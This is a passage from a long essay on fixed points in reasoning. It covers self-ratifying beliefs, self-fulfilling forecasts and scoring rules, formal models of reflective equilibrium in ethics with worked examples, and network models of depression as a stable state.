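A person can also test a set of beliefs by asking whether it implies that they came to hold it in a trustworthy way. The researcher Jessica Taylor calls a set of beliefs that does so self-ratifying. In one of her examples, taken from the economist Robin Hanson, Oscar is more optimistic than his brother Peter. He comes to believe that this is because he inherited a gene that inflates people's expectations of good outcomes, and Peter didn't. Suppose Oscar gives his new restaurant an 80 per cent chance of surviving and Peter gives it 50 per cent. By Oscar's own account, the gene would have added the extra 30 points whatever the restaurant's prospects. If he accepts this explanation, he needs some other reason to keep his estimate at 80 per cent.

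A reader objected that a belief isn't likely to be false just because its cause was random. Taylor replied by imagining someone who states the mass of the sun, then admits that the number came from a random number generator. The number could be right, but nobody should rely on it. Her reply gives Oscar a reason not to rely on his extra optimism. It doesn't follow that he should adopt Peter's 50 per cent, because Peter's pessimism may also have a genetic cause.

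Taylor argues that a set of beliefs that fails this test cannot be trustworthy:

1. Suppose that the set is trustworthy.
2. Then what it implies is probably true.
3. It implies that it is untrustworthy.
4. So it is probably untrustworthy, which contradicts the supposition.

This argument is sound if "trustworthy" covers everything in the set, including its account of itself. It is less convincing if the word means "mostly right". A doctor might make correct diagnoses 95 per cent of the time and still be convinced that she is a fraud. Her beliefs taken together imply that her diagnoses are worthless, yet her patients do well to follow them. The argument shows that she must be wrong about something, which in her case is her opinion of herself. It also applies only to beliefs that count against their own origins. Most people have forgotten where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia,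 but that doesn't make the belief any less reasonable.

Applying the test also requires judging what counts as a trustworthy origin. Taylor describes a psychologist, Beth, who believes that human beings merely respond to stimuli and can't reason about the world. If she is right, she can't have reasoned her way to this theory, and Taylor concludes that it fails. But one reader pointed out that Beth might agree that she wrote her book by responding to one stimulus after another, and see nothing wrong with that. The reader added that other people's standards often look designed to let their own philosophies pass. Taylor answered that self-ratification is a demanding test only when combined with other requirements on what a theory has to explain. Beth still has to explain why responding to stimuli would produce a true book about psychology, which she may or may not be able to do.

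Taylor concedes that some bad sets of beliefs pass the test. For example, someone may believe that God revealed all their beliefs to them, including this one. Their set of beliefs then implies that it has an excellent origin. It can be consistent and self-ratifying even if the person sees none of its flaws. Taylor therefore treats self-ratification as necessary but not sufficient for a good set of beliefs, much as Lewis treated immodesty.

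Another reader doubted even that much, and appealed to mathematical logic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a formal theory containing enough arithmetic, with axioms that a computer could list, can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. But a consistent theory can prove that it is *in*consistent. For example, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it remains so after we add the axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. The reader concluded that the best theories have little to do with their own justification one way or the other.

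Taylor replied that her failing examples are closer to theories that prove something false than to theories that can't prove their own consistency. She added that Gödel's theorem allows limited self-trust. A theory may be able to prove, in n steps, that it has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n² steps.

The reader was not reassured, because an inconsistent theory proves everything and so always has a short proof of this kind, while only some consistent theories do. Suppose that one in ten candidate theories is inconsistent and that half of the consistent ones have such a proof. Finding the proof then raises the chance that a theory is inconsistent from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. The argument is correct, but the effect disappears if nearly every sensible theory also has the proof. Taylor's first reply seems stronger, because Oscar's problem is that he has a specific reason to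 discount his optimism, not that he can't certify it.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Some beliefs affect what they are about. Suppose a singer auditions before three judges and needs at least two of them to like her. Each judge independently likes her with probability x, where x is her own confidence that she will succeed. Her chance of success is then 3x² − 2x³, the function f from the worked example. If she gives herself a 60 per cent chance, her real chance is 64.8 per cent, so her forecast is wrong. Only forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent are accurate. Whether she is sure she will fail or sure she will succeed, she will be right, with zero squared error, so neither accuracy nor squared error helps her choose between those two forecasts.

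Grant Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, argues that a rational person who knows how their confidence affects the outcome must be at a fixed point, because otherwise they would hold one degree of belief while knowing that it made the outcome's chance different. He calls choosing among several fixed points the fixed point selection problem. The standard Bayesian advice, to move to whichever point the evidence leads to, doesn't help here. Reaber also considers rules such as taking the fixed point furthest from 1/2 or closest to it. For the singer, the first rule leaves 0 and 1 tied, and the second selects 0.5, where any small change in confidence would move the singer away from the fixed point.

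An accurate prediction can also have little to do with how things stood before it was made. Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the amount. The donor then rewrites the cheque for £1 less than the prediction, down to a minimum of zero, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The original amount makes no difference in either case. If the second donor gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, no prediction is accurate. Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee one here because it requires continuity, which the sudden drop breaks.

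Armstrong grants that real donors are rarely like this. He worries more about predictions that prompt people to do something new. For example, the owner of a profitable company asks a trusted AI system for next year's profit, and the answer is zero. The owner assumes a disaster is coming and closes the company, which makes the forecast true. One reader suggested asking instead what would happen if the system gave no answer. This removes the loop but requires people to behave normally when the system is silent.

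Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't reliably produce accurate forecasts when the forecasts influence the outcomes. Under a proper scoring rule, such as one based on squared error, people normally expect to score best by reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails when forecasts affect what happens. Suppose a critic's forecast p that a play will succeed makes its chance of success 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. If the critic forecasts certain success, the chance rises to 0.8 and the expected error falls to 0.20. The critic scores better with a forecast they know is wrong, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

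Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at the edge of the range. When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a special rule can bring the best forecast as close to accurate as one likes, but it must penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than the same errors at others. No rule can achieve this accuracy with three or more outcomes.

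They also describe a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate. Squared error gives 10 and 90 per cent the same expected score, although the bank probably survives if the forecast is 10 per cent and probably fails if it is 90. The newspaper could instead repeatedly change its forecast to the probability of a run that its previous forecast produced. This leads to an accurate forecast without rewarding the newspaper for steering events, but the result depends on the starting forecast. From 50 per cent the forecasts fall towards 10, and from 70 per cent they rise towards 90.

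Demski's *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, adds the missing standard. It credits the name to Scott Garrabrant and the ideas to several people. An agent must first limit itself to beliefs that would be accurate if it held them, then choose the one that best serves its goals. The singer should therefore be certain of success. Demski extends this to ordinary action by supposing that a robot's motor turns on because the robot expects it to. Deciding to move is then just settling on the belief that one will move.

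It is hard to learn which beliefs would be accurate. A singer who is certain of failure fails every audition. She would see the same results whether confidence could save her or she had no talent at all, so she cannot learn which is true from any number of auditions. Demski thinks agents can probably learn about attracting fixed points, because events near one push their estimates towards it. Events near a repelling fixed point push their estimates away. For example, if the singer's confidence is 0.51, she succeeds 51.5 per cent of the time, and if she learns from this she will drift further from the fixed point at 0.5.

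A later reviewer of *FixDT* saw nothing wrong with settling for attracting fixed points, and sketched how an agent could use them to learn which of two devices it controls. Demski wants more because the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. In his example, a news network reports as honestly as it can on failing banks and, where several forecasts would be accurate, picks the one with the fewest bank runs. But there are always about 5 per cent more runs than it forecasts, so the network keeps honestly revising its forecasts upward, and the number of runs rises too. The executives could order reporters to cut every figure by 10 per cent, but the forecasts would then be dishonest, and viewers who found out could add the 10 per cent back.

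## Reflective equilibrium as a fixed point of moral reasoning

A counter-inductor's forecasts fail every morning, but moral principles rarely make forecasts that could fail. People instead test a principle against their judgements about particular cases, and sometimes give up a judgement because it conflicts with a principle they find convincing. They are in reflective equilibrium when their principles and judgements agree and neither needs further adjustment.

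Nelson Goodman described this procedure in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls started from "considered judgements", which people make when they are well informed and calm and don't stand to gain from the answer. He called some firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, "provisional fixed points", meaning judgements that principles should fit unless reflection overturns them. In the mathematical sense, the fixed point is the whole equilibrium.

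Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgements and makes only minor changes to those judgements. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories about people and society, and they may revise any judgement. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish the wide process.

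### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into rules that a computer can follow. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with fixed logical relations between them. A person's state consists of their commitments and their theory. The commitments are the sentences they accept, which can't include both a sentence and its negation but may contain a less obvious contradiction. The theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

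Three measures, each at most 1, determine how good a state is. N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

- **Account** measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. Count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence in the content on which the person has no view. Divide the total by N, square it and subtract the result from 1.
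- **Systematicity** is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Subtract 1 from the number of principles, divide by the number of sentences in the content, square it and subtract the result from 1.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of the starting point survives. Count the initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, divide by N, square it and subtract the result from 1. New commitments cost nothing.

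The achievement function combines these measures into a single score,

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1.

The person begins with some initial commitments and any theory, then alternates between two steps. First, they hold the commitments constant and adopt the theory that gives the highest Z. Then they hold the theory constant and adopt the commitments that give the highest Z. If several options tie for best, they keep their current one if it is among them and otherwise pick one at random. They stop when a full round changes neither the theory nor the commitments. Apart from the random choices, one round is a thinking function, and the person stops at one of its fixed points.

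A global optimum is a state with the highest possible Z, given where the person started. A full equilibrium is a global optimum in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

### An example about promises and welfare

Case C, one of the paper's examples, has seven abstract sentences. The following moral claims have the same logical relations.

| Sentence | Does the promise principle imply it? | Does the welfare principle imply it? |
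|---|---|---|
| Promise principle: people ought always to keep their promises | Yes | Implies its negation |
| Welfare principle: if one option helps people more than the others, they ought to take it | Implies its negation | Yes |
| Ann ought to keep a promise that makes no difference to anyone's welfare | Yes | Neither |
| Ben ought to go to a party as he promised, though breaking the promise would help people slightly more | Yes | Implies its negation |
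| Carla ought to repay a poor friend as she promised, which is also what helps most | Yes | Yes |
| Dan ought to break a promise to meet for lunch, so that he can drive an injured stranger to hospital | Implies its negation | Yes |
| Eve, who has promised nothing, ought to help a lost child | Neither | Yes |

The person starts by accepting the five judgements about Ann, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eve, with no view on either principle. These judgements are consistent, and many people would probably accept all of them.

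In step 1 the person chooses the best available theory, which has two principles, the welfare principle and the judgement about Ann. This theory contradicts the judgement about Ben, for a penalty of 1, and implies a position on both general principles, for a penalty of 0.3 each. Account is therefore 1 − (1.6/7)², or about 0.948. Systematicity is 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.980, and faithfulness is still 1, so Z is about 0.970. The welfare principle alone would score 0.952, and a theory that listed all five judgements as principles would score 0.818.

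| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts the welfare principle and the judgement about Ann as the theory | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Reverses the judgement about Ben, accepts the welfare principle and rejects the promise principle | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Removes the judgement about Ann from the theory | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
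| 4 | Stops being committed to the judgement about Ann | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| 5 and 6 | No change | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

The person adds the judgement about Ann to the theory in step 1 and removes it in step 3 because the measures use squares, so a gap adds more to the total when there are already others. Leaving Ann out in step 1 would have raised the total for mismatches from 1.6 to 2.6. By step 3 there are no mismatches, and the first one raises the total by less than the person gains from having a simpler theory.

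The person ends in a full equilibrium. They accept the welfare principle and everything it implies, deny that Ben ought to go to the party, and have no view about Ann. But there was a tie in step 1. The promise principle, with the judgement about Eve as a second principle, would have scored the same. If the random choice had gone that way, the person would have accepted the promise principle, denied that Dan ought to drive the stranger to hospital, and had no view about the lost child. This state also scores 0.992. The two endpoints agree about Carla but contradict each other about Ben, Dan and both principles, so the same starting point can lead to either of two incompatible moralities.

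Many people would want neither, and would look for a principle such as "keep your promises unless something serious is at stake", which fits the judgements about both Ben and Dan. The model can't produce this principle because it isn't on the list, whereas people can think of new ones. Step 4 is also a small instance of Armstrong's worry about premature stopping, since the person reaches agreement partly by no longer caring about a case their theory doesn't cover.

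### Why the process always ends

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls. At each step the person picks the best option, and keeping what they have is always one of the options.

They also prove that the process always ends at a fixed point. With seven sentences, there are only 3⁷, or 2,187, possible sets of commitments, because the person can accept, reject or have no view on each one. The number of theories is also finite. Since the person only makes changes that raise the score, the changes must eventually stop.

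Neither proof shows that the person stops at the best state. To find out how often the model does, Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting positions, with the same seven sentences and the same weights. The fixed point was a global optimum in 95 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of those optima were full equilibria, so about 71 per cent of all runs ended in a full equilibrium. They then ran the model 500 times from the starting positions of their four worked examples, with random weights. This time 88 per cent of the fixed points were global optima and 65 per cent of those were full equilibria, or about 57 per cent of all runs.

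Some runs miss the global optimum because the person can revise only their theory or only their commitments at each step. If raising the score requires changing both at once, they stay at a local optimum, as natural selection does in Elster's account.

A global optimum can also fall short of full equilibrium, because matching theory and commitments perfectly may sacrifice too much faithfulness. Step 4 of the example came close to this. Dropping the judgement about Ann gained about 0.007 in weighted account and lost about 0.006 in weighted faithfulness. If the weight on faithfulness were 0.12 instead of 0.1, and the weight on systematicity 0.53, the person would keep the judgement and stop there. That state would be a global optimum for those weights, but their theory wouldn't explain the judgement.

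### Wider tests

These results came from a small, tidy example in which two principles each cover most of the list. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely. Their *Introduction* describes 576,000 set-ups, with lists of six to nine sentences, randomly generated logical relations and starting commitments, and 36 combinations of weights. They compared the original model with three variants. One replaced the squares with plain distances, one allowed the person to change their view of only one sentence at each step, and one did both.

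| Version | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that the process reaches | Fixed points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 9.3% |
| Original, one sentence at a time | 33% | 27% | 5.2% |
| Plain distances | 73% | 33% | 23.5% |
| Plain distances, one sentence at a time | 45% | 14% | 19.8% |

The first two columns come from the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, and the last from *Full RE States*. Only 11.5 per cent of the original model's global optima are full equilibria, so a better search wouldn't produce many more of them. According to the chapter *Consistency*, the commitments at 27 per cent of the original model's fixed points still contain a hidden contradiction, down from about 45 per cent of the starting sets. A person can evidently reach a fixed point with inconsistent moral views.

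The drop from about 71 per cent to 9 probably reflects the choice of weights as well as the less orderly lists. Freivogel and Cacean included weights as high as 0.8 on faithfulness, and people who care that much about their starting views will often keep judgements that no theory covers. With plain distances the effect is exact, because each judgement that the theory fails to cover lowers the score by α_A/N if the person keeps it and by α_F/N if they drop it. If account has the larger weight, the person drops every such judgement, and every global optimum is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has the larger weight, the person never gives up an initial commitment at a global optimum. Critics such as Richard Brandt have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, and with plain distances a small change in them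 can turn the complaint from completely true to completely false.

Freivogel and Cacean conclude in their *Summary* that the results depend on the set-up, so they can't give a general verdict on the model. They also warn against extending the results to longer lists. One philosopher's reconstruction of a well-known article on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences, which would give about 850 billion possible sets of commitments to compare at every revision. No person could compare that many, so the versions that change one sentence at a time are more realistic. But they are worse at finding global optima and become less reliable as the list grows.

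### The gambler

The first serious objection concerned Goodman's original use of the method, which was to justify rules of inference. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, used psychological experiments to argue that plainly invalid rules pass his test. Their best-known example is the gambler's fallacy. A gambler thinks that after five tails in a row a coin is more likely to land heads. He also accepts the general rule that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. His judgment about the coin agrees with his rule, so he can reflect on both without finding anything to change. Stich later rejected reflective equilibrium altogether as a test of good reasoning.

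A defender can answer that the gambler has reached only a narrow equilibrium. In a wide one, he would also have to consider probability theory. Of the 64 equally likely sequences of six tosses, two begin with five tails, and only one of those ends in heads. If he accepts that earlier tosses don't affect later ones, his rule conflicts with that belief, and he will probably give up the rule.

This answer works for gamblers who would change their minds after hearing the whole argument. But others may hear it and still feel certain that the coin is due to land heads. If such a person has adjusted his other beliefs to fit this one, a defender of the method has to say that the fallacy is justified for him or admit that equilibrium isn't enough for justification.

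### Monstrous starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a similar problem for ethics in 2010. They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the judgement that people are morally required to kill at random. Rawls's conditions don't exclude this judgement, because a calm, well-informed and disinterested person can still hold it. If the person keeps it throughout their reflection, it can be part of their equilibrium.

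In the formal model, someone with an abhorrent moral view can have a perfect score before they begin to reflect. Suppose a person starts with the principle that people ought to kill at random, and accepts everything on the list that follows from it and nothing else. With that principle as their theory, account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1, so Z is 1. The decent person with mixed judgements about promises can't get above 0.992.

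This happens because Z measures coherence and faithfulness to the starting views. It depends only on how many sentences the person accepts and how they are logically related, not on their content. If we replaced the promise principle with "people ought always to obey the leader", and changed the other sentences to keep the same logical relations, every number in the example would stay the same. Faithfulness also mostly determines the choice between equally coherent theories. Freivogel and Cacean left out weights of zero on faithfulness because every single-principle theory, combined with commitments to exactly what it implies, would then be a global optimum. The seven-sentence example would have 14 of these, one for each sentence and one for each negation.

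Beisbart and colleagues don't claim that Z measures moral truth, and they say their model represents the narrow version of the method. So a high value of Z is a sign of moral truth only if the starting judgements are already fairly reliable, or if what is good depends on what people would endorse after ideal reflection.

One response is to admit only those starting judgements that a person has some independent justification for. Most defenders of the method reject this, since the purpose of reflection is to decide which judgements are justified. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues against selecting judgements in advance. Defenders rely on the process instead. They say that a person who considers all the relevant principles and arguments usually ends up with more credible views than someone who has thought about only a few cases, and may well give up a monstrous judgement along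 the way.

Carl Knight compares someone who still endorses random killing to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism. The scientist may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and we don't usually blame the procedure. This is a fair reply to the demand that a method should work for everybody. But ethics has no equivalent of the fossils that other scientists can dig up to contradict the creationist. Critics of random killing can only offer other moral judgements, which that person doesn't share.

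Thomas Scanlon, another defender, goes further and concedes that we can accept that someone was well informed and searched conscientiously for reflective equilibrium without concluding that they are justified in holding the principles they reached. That seems right, but it means we have to judge the killer by something other than whether they are in equilibrium, such as our own moral views.

### How much widening helps

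The wide version gives people more ways to discover a mistake. Manuel Cordes gives an example in a collection that *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) introduces. British law had a principle against trying people again for the same crime. Once DNA testing existed, this principle clashed with what people thought was right in particular cases, and Britain abandoned it. New facts can upset an equilibrium even if nobody has changed their basic values.

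Widening helps only if the additional beliefs have some support of their own. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version after Rawls, therefore required that background theories not depend entirely on the same judgements as the principles they support. Suppose the killer defends random killing by claiming that human life has no value, but believes this only because random killing seems right to him. Adding this claim gives him no more reason to accept his system of beliefs.

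Background theories can also cast doubt on judgements that nearly everyone shares. Most people think it is worse to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert it towards him by pulling a lever. Peter Singer argues that this is an emotional response that evolved when people could kill only at close range, and so has no moral importance. In a 2015 experiment cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and wording of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgements, and expertise didn't reduce the effect. Defenders reply that people can take these findings into account when they look for a wide equilibrium. They can, but asking the philosophers to reflect didn't reduce the effect either, so knowing about a bias may not be enough to remove it.

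Singer and others complain that a method which absorbs every criticism is nearly empty. If wide reflective equilibrium means considering every argument, including those about how to do ethics, it amounts to thinking hard. Scanlon accepts most of this but points out that the method still rules some things out, such as declaring a class of judgements justified, or excluding one, before reflection starts. So the method has some content, though most of it is a ban on settling questions without reflection.

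In the same collection, Beisbart and Brun argue that one version of reflective equilibrium can meet all the main objections. This version does not require the view that coherence is what justifies beliefs. Wibren van der Burg concedes more, arguing that we need not show that the method leads to truth, because our views will always contain mistakes. Both positions are easier to defend than the claim that agreement between principles and judgements shows that the principles are true, but they make equilibrium weaker evidence of goodness.

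### Whether different people converge

If people from very different backgrounds reached the same equilibrium, that would be some evidence that the equilibrium depended on more than their starting points. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the formal model to test whether different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. He generated 13,000 sets of logical relations between seven sentences and, for each one, two random sets of starting commitments to represent two people thinking about the same topic. He counted only full equilibria and chose weights that tend to produce them.

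Slightly over half of the 26,000 starting positions led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of those led to only one. In 2,444 pairs of people, each person had exactly one full equilibrium, but the two people had the same one in only 648 of these pairs (27 per cent).

People can also get closer without ending in the same place. Freivogel called two people's commitments compatible if they could be combined without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of the pairs of starting commitments were compatible, compared with 31 per cent of the pairs of endpoints. He attributes the improvement to systematicity, which leads people towards the relatively few theories that explain a lot with few principles. But 17 per cent of the pairs that began compatible became incompatible. This can happen when any theory that covers both people's judgements is complicated, and each person chooses a simpler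 theory that rules out the other's.

Critics also complain that the method could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of logical relations and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only about 22 different endpoints, so most combinations of views are not equilibria. However, in all 30 cases, every individual sentence was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its negation. Belonging to somebody's equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that a particular claim is true.

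Freivogel doesn't find this troubling, because people who discover they have reached very different equilibria have a reason to look again. Scanlon similarly recommends tracing a disagreement back to its source, which could be a different starting judgement or a different revision along the way. If both routes still look reasonable, he would say that both views are justified. This is a coherent account of justification, but two conflicting views can't both be true if there is one correct answer.

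In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) are less optimistic. In their model, people meet new cases one at a time rather than starting with a complete list. When an intuition about a case conflicts with a person's principle, they can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the principle or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Each person reaches an equilibrium, but different people tend to reach different ones. Even people who start with the same principle and share intuitions can diverge, because they resolve conflicts in different ways.

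A later paper by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, which Brun and colleagues summarise, lets the people in the model communicate. They see how others have classified a case and take this into account, especially when their own principle and intuition disagree. The more they communicate, the more likely the group is to settle on one principle. This shows that shared equilibria are feasible, but communication also makes them weaker evidence for the principle. If people agree partly because they have copied one another, a thousand of them may support it little more than the first few did.

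Folke Tersman suggests another way to reduce disagreement, by changing what people start with. He argues that if someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with you about a case, your judgement about it doesn't count as a considered judgement, and you should set it aside. People who do this are less likely to reach radically different equilibria, but Tersman concedes that they also have less to base a choice on. Suppose two people who disagree about promises and welfare set aside everything except their shared judgement that Carla ought to repay her friend. In the formal model, the promise principle, the welfare principle and the bare judgement about Carla can then each be the theory in a full equilibrium with a score of 1, so the score doesn't favour any of them. Because either principle implies five other sentences on which the two people have no view, the revision rules would leave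 them both with only the bare judgement, so they would agree about Carla but have no view on anything else.

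## Depression, contentment and equanimity as stable states

People can rate their mood several times a day, so psychologists have looked for fixed points in moods more directly than in moral views. Major depression is the best-studied candidate, though most people who stay depressed want to recover. Experienced meditators describe states of calm and bliss that they strongly approve of, but it is less clear how stable these states are.

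### Symptoms that sustain one another

On the network view of depression, the symptoms help cause one another, whereas on another view a single underlying illness produces them all, as measles produces spots. Someone who sleeps badly gets tired, can't concentrate, falls behind at work, feels worthless, and then lies awake thinking about it. *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) simulates this process.

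Their model has 14 symptoms, each either on or off. They estimated the links between symptoms from interviews with 8,973 twins. At each step, a symptom is on with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(b − A)),

where b is the symptom's threshold and A is the input it receives from the symptoms that were on at the previous step, plus any stress. Cramer and colleagues multiplied all the links by 0.8, 1.1 or 2 to represent people whose symptoms are weakly, moderately or strongly linked. Each simulated person began with no symptoms and no stress. With weak links, as many as seven symptoms came on together, but they soon went away by themselves. With moderate links there were more symptoms, but they still cleared up quickly. With strong links the person soon had nearly all the symptoms and never recovered.

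Next they slowly raised and lowered the stress. With strong links, the person went from almost no symptoms to almost all of them when stress reached about 2, and the symptoms lasted until stress fell to about −4. The scale is arbitrary, but a negative value could stand for unusually good conditions, such as a long rest with plenty of support. Removing the stress that started an episode may therefore not end it. In one of the paper's examples, marital problems trigger a depression that continues after the couple have solved them.

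A simpler version shows why. Suppose that every symptom has a threshold of 5.5 and adds 1 to the input of each of the other 13 when it is on. If we ignore chance, and a share p of the symptoms is on, the share at the next step is

1/(1 + e^(5.5 − 13p − S)),

where S is the stress. With no stress and no symptoms, each symptom's input is 5.5 below its threshold, so almost none come on. If all 14 are on, each gets an input of 13 from the others, which is 7.5 above its threshold, so they keep one another on without any stress. Both states are attracting fixed points, and between them is a repelling one at about five symptoms. The table shows how many symptoms the person settles at if stress slowly rises from −5 to 3 and then slowly falls again.

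| Stress | −5 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms while stress rises | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 14.0 |
| Symptoms while stress falls | 0.0 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

With these numbers, the healthy fixed point disappears when stress rises above about 2, and the depressed one disappears when stress falls below about −4, as in the full simulation. If each symptom adds only 0.3 to the others' input, the slope of the function is never more than 0.975. The function is then a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point at each level of stress. A person whose symptoms are this weakly linked can still become very depressed under heavy stress, but will recover once the stress is gone.

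*A mathematical model for depression and resilience* (2026) reaches a bleaker result with different equations. It tracks a person's symptoms and the influence of their past depressive states. It calls the fixed point where both are 0 "bliss" and the one where both are 1 "despair". Bliss attracts nearby states if an environmental quantity, e, is below 1, while despair attracts them whenever e is above 0, however small e is. When e is between 0 and 1, where the person ends up therefore depends on where they start. The name "bliss" overstates what the model describes, since a person without symptoms may still be bored or lonely. Neither model shows whether contentment is stable.

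### Slow recovery as a warning sign

If moods have tipping points, people should recover more slowly from small upsets as they approach one, an effect researchers call critical slowing down. In the simplified model with no stress, about 6 per cent of a small disturbance to the healthy state remains after one step, compared with about 17 per cent at a stress of 1 and about 83 per cent at a stress of 2. When recovery is slow, a bad morning still affects the evening's mood, so successive mood ratings become more alike and the swings get larger.

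In *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression*, Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014) looked for these signs in emotions recorded by healthy people and patients. They found that the signs were related to the chance of an upcoming shift into or out of depression, and concluded that mood may have alternative stable states.

Later work has been less encouraging. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, followed 37 formerly depressed people who were coming off antidepressants. The participants recorded their mood five times a day for four months, giving about 524 ratings each. Warning signs preceded a recurrence in only 32.9 per cent of participants. People who relapsed had over three times as many warning signs as those who stayed well, and their moods more often became increasingly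 variable. But a rise in the similarity of successive ratings, which is the more direct measure of slow recovery, wasn't significantly more common among them. The signs seem real, but too many relapses occur without them for doctors to find them very useful.

Early warning signals may sometimes fail because the person did not start near an attracting fixed point, which the method assumes, as Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*. Someone with rapidly switching bipolar disorder may instead be in a cycle, where mood and energy rise and fall in turn. Their moods would become less variable as they recovered, so a researcher looking for growing swings would miss the change. Tipping points do seem to occur in at least one change of mental state, since *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*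 reports that people cross one on the way to sleep.

### Whether depression is a fixed point

Cramer and colleagues estimated the links between symptoms by comparing different people at one interview, then used them to simulate one person over time, which they acknowledge is a large step. Tired people may often sleep badly even if a bad night doesn't make any particular person tired the next day. They also chose the multiplier of 2 rather than measuring it in depressed patients. The simulation therefore shows that linked symptoms could keep someone depressed, but not how often this happens.

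Cui, Lunansky and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the stability landscapes of psychological networks*, used nine symptoms from the same twin study to work out how stable each number of symptoms is. They picture the result as a landscape where a ball rolls downhill towards more common states. The only valley was at zero symptoms. The ground was fairly flat around six symptoms, so a person might stay there for a while but would probably drift back to health. When they made the links between symptoms 20 per cent stronger and the thresholds 20 per cent weaker, a valley appeared at all nine symptoms. But this landscape describes the whole group. Some people could have a deep second valley even if many have none, and researchers can't yet calculate landscapes for individuals.

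Whether stronger links between symptoms make people more vulnerable depends on the statistical model. *Mapping the dynamics of idiographic network models to the network theory* (Hoekstra, de Ron et al., 2026) compared three models. In the one that codes symptoms as 1 or 0, stronger links led to worse symptoms, but only for some settings. In the one that uses 1 or −1, stronger links could also make the healthy state more stable, because absent symptoms helped keep one another absent. In the third, which is the most popular for tracking individuals, link strength affected how much symptoms varied but not how severe they were. These differences may help explain why some studies of patients find stronger links and others don't.

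Using brain recordings, researchers at Mount Sinai found that certain brain states associated with depression occurred more often than usual and were harder for the brain to leave, but lasted for shorter periods. If this is right, depression is fixed only in the weaker sense that ignores detail, since the brain keeps leaving these states and coming back. Other researchers asked people in Spain and Germany to rate their feelings several times a day, and found signs of two stable levels in about half of them. So there is reasonable evidence that some people's moods have more than one stable level, but much less evidence that strongly linked symptoms are the reason.

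### Trying to get out

Rumination shows how disapproving of a state can help keep it going. *When Memory Governs Memory* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a teacher who is tense before a class and thinks the students must not notice. He tries to control his face and voice, which makes him stiffer, and the stiffness convinces him that they will notice.

In Suzuki's model, the same person can calm down or get steadily worse depending on how much of this history has built up. Suppose, to simplify, that the teacher's distress would halve every hour if he left it alone, but that his efforts to control it add back 10 per cent of the hour's starting level for each earlier episode. After four episodes, distress still falls by a tenth each hour. After six, it grows by a tenth each hour, although the class is no more frightening than before. Suzuki's paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but it draws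 on experiments in which trying to suppress a thought made it come back more often. The size of this effect varies between people and tasks.

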